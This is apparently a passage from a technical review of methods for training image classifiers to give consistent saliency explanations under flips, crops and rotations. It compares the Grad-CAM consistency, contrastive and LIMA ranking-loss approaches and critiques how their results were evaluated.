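Guo and colleagues think that shifts helped little because convolutional networks already handle them well. But their 32-pixel shift equals the distance between neighbouring cells of ResNet-50's last grid, so the strides line up again after the shift and aliasing can occur only near the edges. A 16-pixel shift would have been a harder test.

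The penalty on the maps doesn't account for all of the improvement. For mirror reflections, penalizing only differences between the two predictions raised the result from 84.2% to 85.4%, more than half of the full gain to 86.3%.

In *Explainable Models with Consistent Interpretations*, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2021) placed a training picture in a 2 by 2 grid with three pictures of other classes. They penalized the absolute difference between the grid's Grad-CAM map and a target map, which was the picture's own Grad-CAM map in its cell and zero in the other three. In ResNet-50, the share of the map in the wrong cells fell from 21.5% to 7.4%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1% to 74.4%.

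Their method thus trains networks to ignore neighbouring pictures, not to give consistent maps under rotation or scaling. *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, a later paper by the same two researchers and others, returned to geometric changes: scaling, cropping and mirror reflection. It also compares each map with the maps of other pictures. Let s be the cosine similarity between Te(x) and e(Tx), and sⱼ the similarity between Te(x) and the map of another picture j. The penalty is

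−log [exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ))],

with τ = 0.5. It is small if the two maps of the same picture are alike and the maps of different pictures are not.

Without the comparison with other pictures, a network could satisfy the consistency penalty by producing a uniform map, because such a map stays uniform after a crop or reflection. The next table shows that this happens with ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

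| Training | Accuracy | Share of the Grad-CAM map in the object's box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 54.8% |
| Grids of four pictures | 74.4% | 59.4% |
| Contrastive penalty | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| Same, without the other pictures | 74.8% | 39.8% |

*Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency* (2021) uses a plain squared difference, which offers no such protection by itself.

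### Consistent maps from an unchanged decision

All these penalties assume that the map is faithful. Pillai and Pirsiavash say they take the explanation method as given. Jiao and colleagues object that if the map is unfaithful, training can make two maps agree while the network keeps using different evidence in the two pictures.

For example, suppose a network has two cells in its last grid, one over a car's wheels and one over the road, and the score for "car" is the sum of the two cells. In the upright picture the wheels contribute 3 and the road 0, so the map is (3, 0). In the rotated picture the wheels contribute 0 and the road 3, so the map, once rotated back, is (0, 3). The penalty is meant to make the network use the wheels in both pictures. But each cell of a deep network draws on an area much wider than its own square, so the network could instead move the road's contribution into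 the cell over the wheels. Both maps would then be (3, 0) and the penalty would be zero, although the score of the rotated picture would still depend entirely on the road.

The contrastive experiments hint that training can change the Grad-CAM map without moving the network's evidence onto the object. Training raised the share of the Grad-CAM map inside the object's box by 17 percentage points, but with another attribution method, contrastive top-down attention, the share rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%. That method started from a higher value, but its share could still have risen more if the network had moved its evidence onto the object. However, the insertion score of the Grad-CAM maps improved from 0.486 to 0.522, so training may have changed more than the maps' appearance.

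In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) give better evidence that maps and decisions can diverge. They trained ResNet-18 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients were X-rayed from one side of the body, front or back, and in the test data most were X-rayed from the other. An ordinarily trained network learned the direction of the X-ray and got an AUC of 0.20. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one, and guessing gives 0.5.

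Penalising gradients outside the regions that experts had marked raised the overlap between the gradient map and those regions from 0.10 to 0.17, but the AUC reached only 0.49. Another penalty, which compared the network's internal activations for an X-ray with those for a copy whose unmarked pixels had been shuffled, raised the AUC to 0.68 but lowered the overlap to 0.08. In a second experiment, on enlarged hearts, each penalty improved both the gradient maps and the AUC.

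These penalties relied on expert markings rather than agreement between transformed images, and a misleading cue can also lie inside the marked region. The results show that a better map does not guarantee a better decision, but they don't prove that Grad-CAM consistency fails in the same way.

### Training on the regions that preserve the label

Jiao and colleagues replace the gradient map with a search that tests the network's output directly. They start with a trained network and divide each training picture into 16 regions. The search, called LIMA, begins with a black picture and reveals one region at a time. At each step it chooses the region that gives the revealed set the highest total of three scores:

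- the probability of the predicted class when only the set is visible
- the network's overall confidence in that partial picture
- one minus the probability of the class when the set is hidden and the rest is visible.

If a headlight and a wheel alone give "car" a probability of 0.6, the first score is 0.6. If hiding them leaves a probability of 0.3, the third score is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The search stops when the first score reaches a threshold of 0.7, and it returns an ordered list of regions that are sufficient for the label.

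A list can't be adjusted by small steps as a map can, so training uses a ranking loss. Suppose the search on the original picture chose the headlight first and the wheel second. In the mirrored picture, the headlight should again score higher than any other region at the first step. At the second step, with the headlight already visible, the wheel should score highest. For each rival region r, the penalty is

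max(0, score with r − score with the target region + δ),

where δ is a safety margin. With δ = 0.1, a target score of 1.30 and a rival score of 1.35, the penalty is 0.15. A rival score of 1.10 costs nothing. Training averages these penalties over all steps and rivals. It adds a second term, max(0, 0.7 − p + δ), where p is the class probability once all the target regions are visible in the mirrored picture. This makes the same regions sufficient there too.

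The penalty applies only when the network classifies the original picture correctly and with high confidence, and the regions found cover less than a set share of the picture. Otherwise, only the classification error counts. This filter removes unreliable targets, but it also removes pictures that the network classifies with low confidence, where its evidence may be least consistent. The filter also doesn't check that the regions lie on the object. If a patch of snow is enough for the network to classify a picture correctly and confidently as "husky", the snow becomes the target for the mirrored picture.

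This loss closes the loophole in the car example, because hiding the road lowers the rotated picture's score no matter where the network stores the road's contribution. But the network sees its selected regions on black, so it can satisfy the loss by learning to handle black gaps without changing how it classifies complete pictures. The black fill can also act as evidence, a problem that activation-deactivation was designed to avoid.

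The search is slow, so Jiao and colleagues considered only four candidate regions at a time and applied the penalty once every 20 training steps. With these limits, an epoch took 5.4 hours for the transformer ViT-B/16, the same as contrastive training and about twice as long as ordinary training.

### Results for transformers

Jiao and colleagues measured stability only for transformers and only under mirror reflection. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes. The two earlier methods were designed for Grad-CAM on convolutional networks, but here they use Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for transformers.

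| Training | Accuracy | Stability | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 0.14 | 0.450 | 0.136 |
| Grids of four pictures | 91.9% | 0.14 | 0.427 | 0.100 |
| Contrastive penalty | 92.6% | 0.13 | 0.410 | 0.313 |
| Ranking loss | 93.3% | 0.27 | 0.684 | 0.052 |

On the larger ViT-L/16, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23.

The comparison gives the ranking loss an advantage, because LIMA supplied both the training targets and the explanations for all four rows. The insertion score is the area under the curve of the first of LIMA's three scores during the search, and the deletion score is the same area for the third. Training with the ranking loss rewarded both. The earlier methods were trained to make gradient maps consistent, but the table has no scores for those maps. The ranking loss had no clear lead when Jiao and colleagues used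 Grad-ECLIP to check whether maps lay on the object. In the pointing game on ViT-B/16, it scored 0.864, compared with 0.866 for the baseline and 0.884 for the grid method.

Another problem with the increase in stability is that smaller regions alone could raise the score. The score is the overlap between the regions found before and after reflection, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If that total exceeds two thirds of the picture, the overlap is multiplied by the share of the picture left uncovered. Before training, LIMA's regions covered 55% of the picture on average. Two unrelated regions of this size would have an overlap of about 0.38 and together cover 80% of the picture, which reduces their score to 0.08. After training, the regions covered 31%, and two unrelated regions of that size would score 0.18, without any reduction.

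Smaller regions alone could therefore raise the score by about 0.10, compared with the published rise of 0.13. This estimate is rough because it uses average sizes, and other tables in the same paper give the area after training as 24% or 37%. Size probably isn't the whole explanation, because a version of the loss with only the confidence score left the regions at 55% but still reached a stability of 0.25. Comparing regions of a fixed size, say the best quarter of each picture, would show how much more consistent the network's evidence had become.

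### Results for convolutional networks

For convolutional networks, Jiao and colleagues report accuracy but not the stability of explanations. They tested ten crops per picture, rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees in both directions, four distortions that stretch the corners, and reductions to 50–80% of the original size. The table shows the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points.

| Network | Unchanged pictures | Crop | Rotation | Corner distortion | Scaling | Average of the four |
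|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.69 | +0.63 | +0.85 | +0.55 |
| ConvNeXt-B | −0.30 | −0.13 | −0.16 | +0.79 | +0.82 | +0.33 |

This test is less circular, because accuracy doesn't depend on LIMA. But the gains are small, and rotation made ConvNeXt-B slightly worse. Jiao and colleagues don't say whether the baseline networks received the same extra training without the penalty. They report the effect of extra training separately for ViT-B/16, where it raised accuracy on unchanged pictures from 81.4% to 82.2%, and the ranking loss brought it to 82.6%.

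A network can classify an object correctly at every angle while using different parts of it, so even a larger gain in accuracy would not show that explanations had become more consistent. The ranking loss also has not been compared with Grad-CAM training on the convolutional networks that Grad-CAM training was designed for.

### Scoring a network on its own training target

Guo and colleagues report that their training reduced the inconsistency of maps under reflection from 93.23 to 2.85, measured by the same squared difference as in the loss. Part of this reduction could come from smaller scores, because dividing every score in both maps by ten divides the squared difference by a hundred.

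*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* also reports its own penalty, which fell from 3.15 to 2.64 for ResNet-50 on unseen pictures, with 31 other pictures in each comparison. This shows that the effect extends beyond the training pictures, but not that each map follows its picture better. The penalty can also fall because all the maps become more compact, which makes maps of different pictures less similar. If that similarity fell from 0.7 to 0.3 while the similarity between the two maps of one picture stayed at 0.9, the penalty would fall from 3.08 to 2.34.

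A more convincing evaluation would avoid measuring the quantity that training optimized. For example, after training with LIMA on reflections, one could rotate the pictures, compute LRP maps, and replace the marked pixels with noise instead of black. If the same parts of the object still determined the score at every angle, it would be hard to attribute the improvement to optimizing that quantity.

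### Backgrounds and other viewpoints

None of these experiments shows that training makes explanations consistent when the background changes or the object turns out of the picture plane. Pillai and Pirsiavash's grids come closest to showing this for backgrounds, but each object keeps its original surroundings inside its cell, so a network that recognises ships by the surrounding water could still satisfy the penalty perfectly.

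*Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning* tested ResNet-50 on photographs of objects in unusual situations, such as a person riding a giraffe. Contrastive training raised the share of the Grad-CAM map that fell inside the object's bounding box from 51.7% to 74.2%, but accuracy fell from 40.7% to 38.3%. If the network had come to rely less on familiar surroundings, its accuracy would probably have risen. The test also didn't include photographs of the same object on different backgrounds.

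The only evidence on viewpoint is the accuracy of a transformer. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and surroundings, Jiao and colleagues report 40.9% for ViT-B/16 with the ranking loss, 39.1% with the contrastive penalty and 36.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. ObjectNet changes pose and background together, and Jiao and colleagues computed no explanations for it. Their corner distortions imitate a flat photograph seen at an angle, so the distorted images never show a new side of the object.

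Extending the loss to new backgrounds is fairly simple in principle, because the object's pixels stay in place and the penalty could compare the two maps only at those pixels. Extending it to a turned object is harder, because the penalty would have to compare matching points on the object's surface. This would require the object's pose in every training picture, as CAVE's training does.
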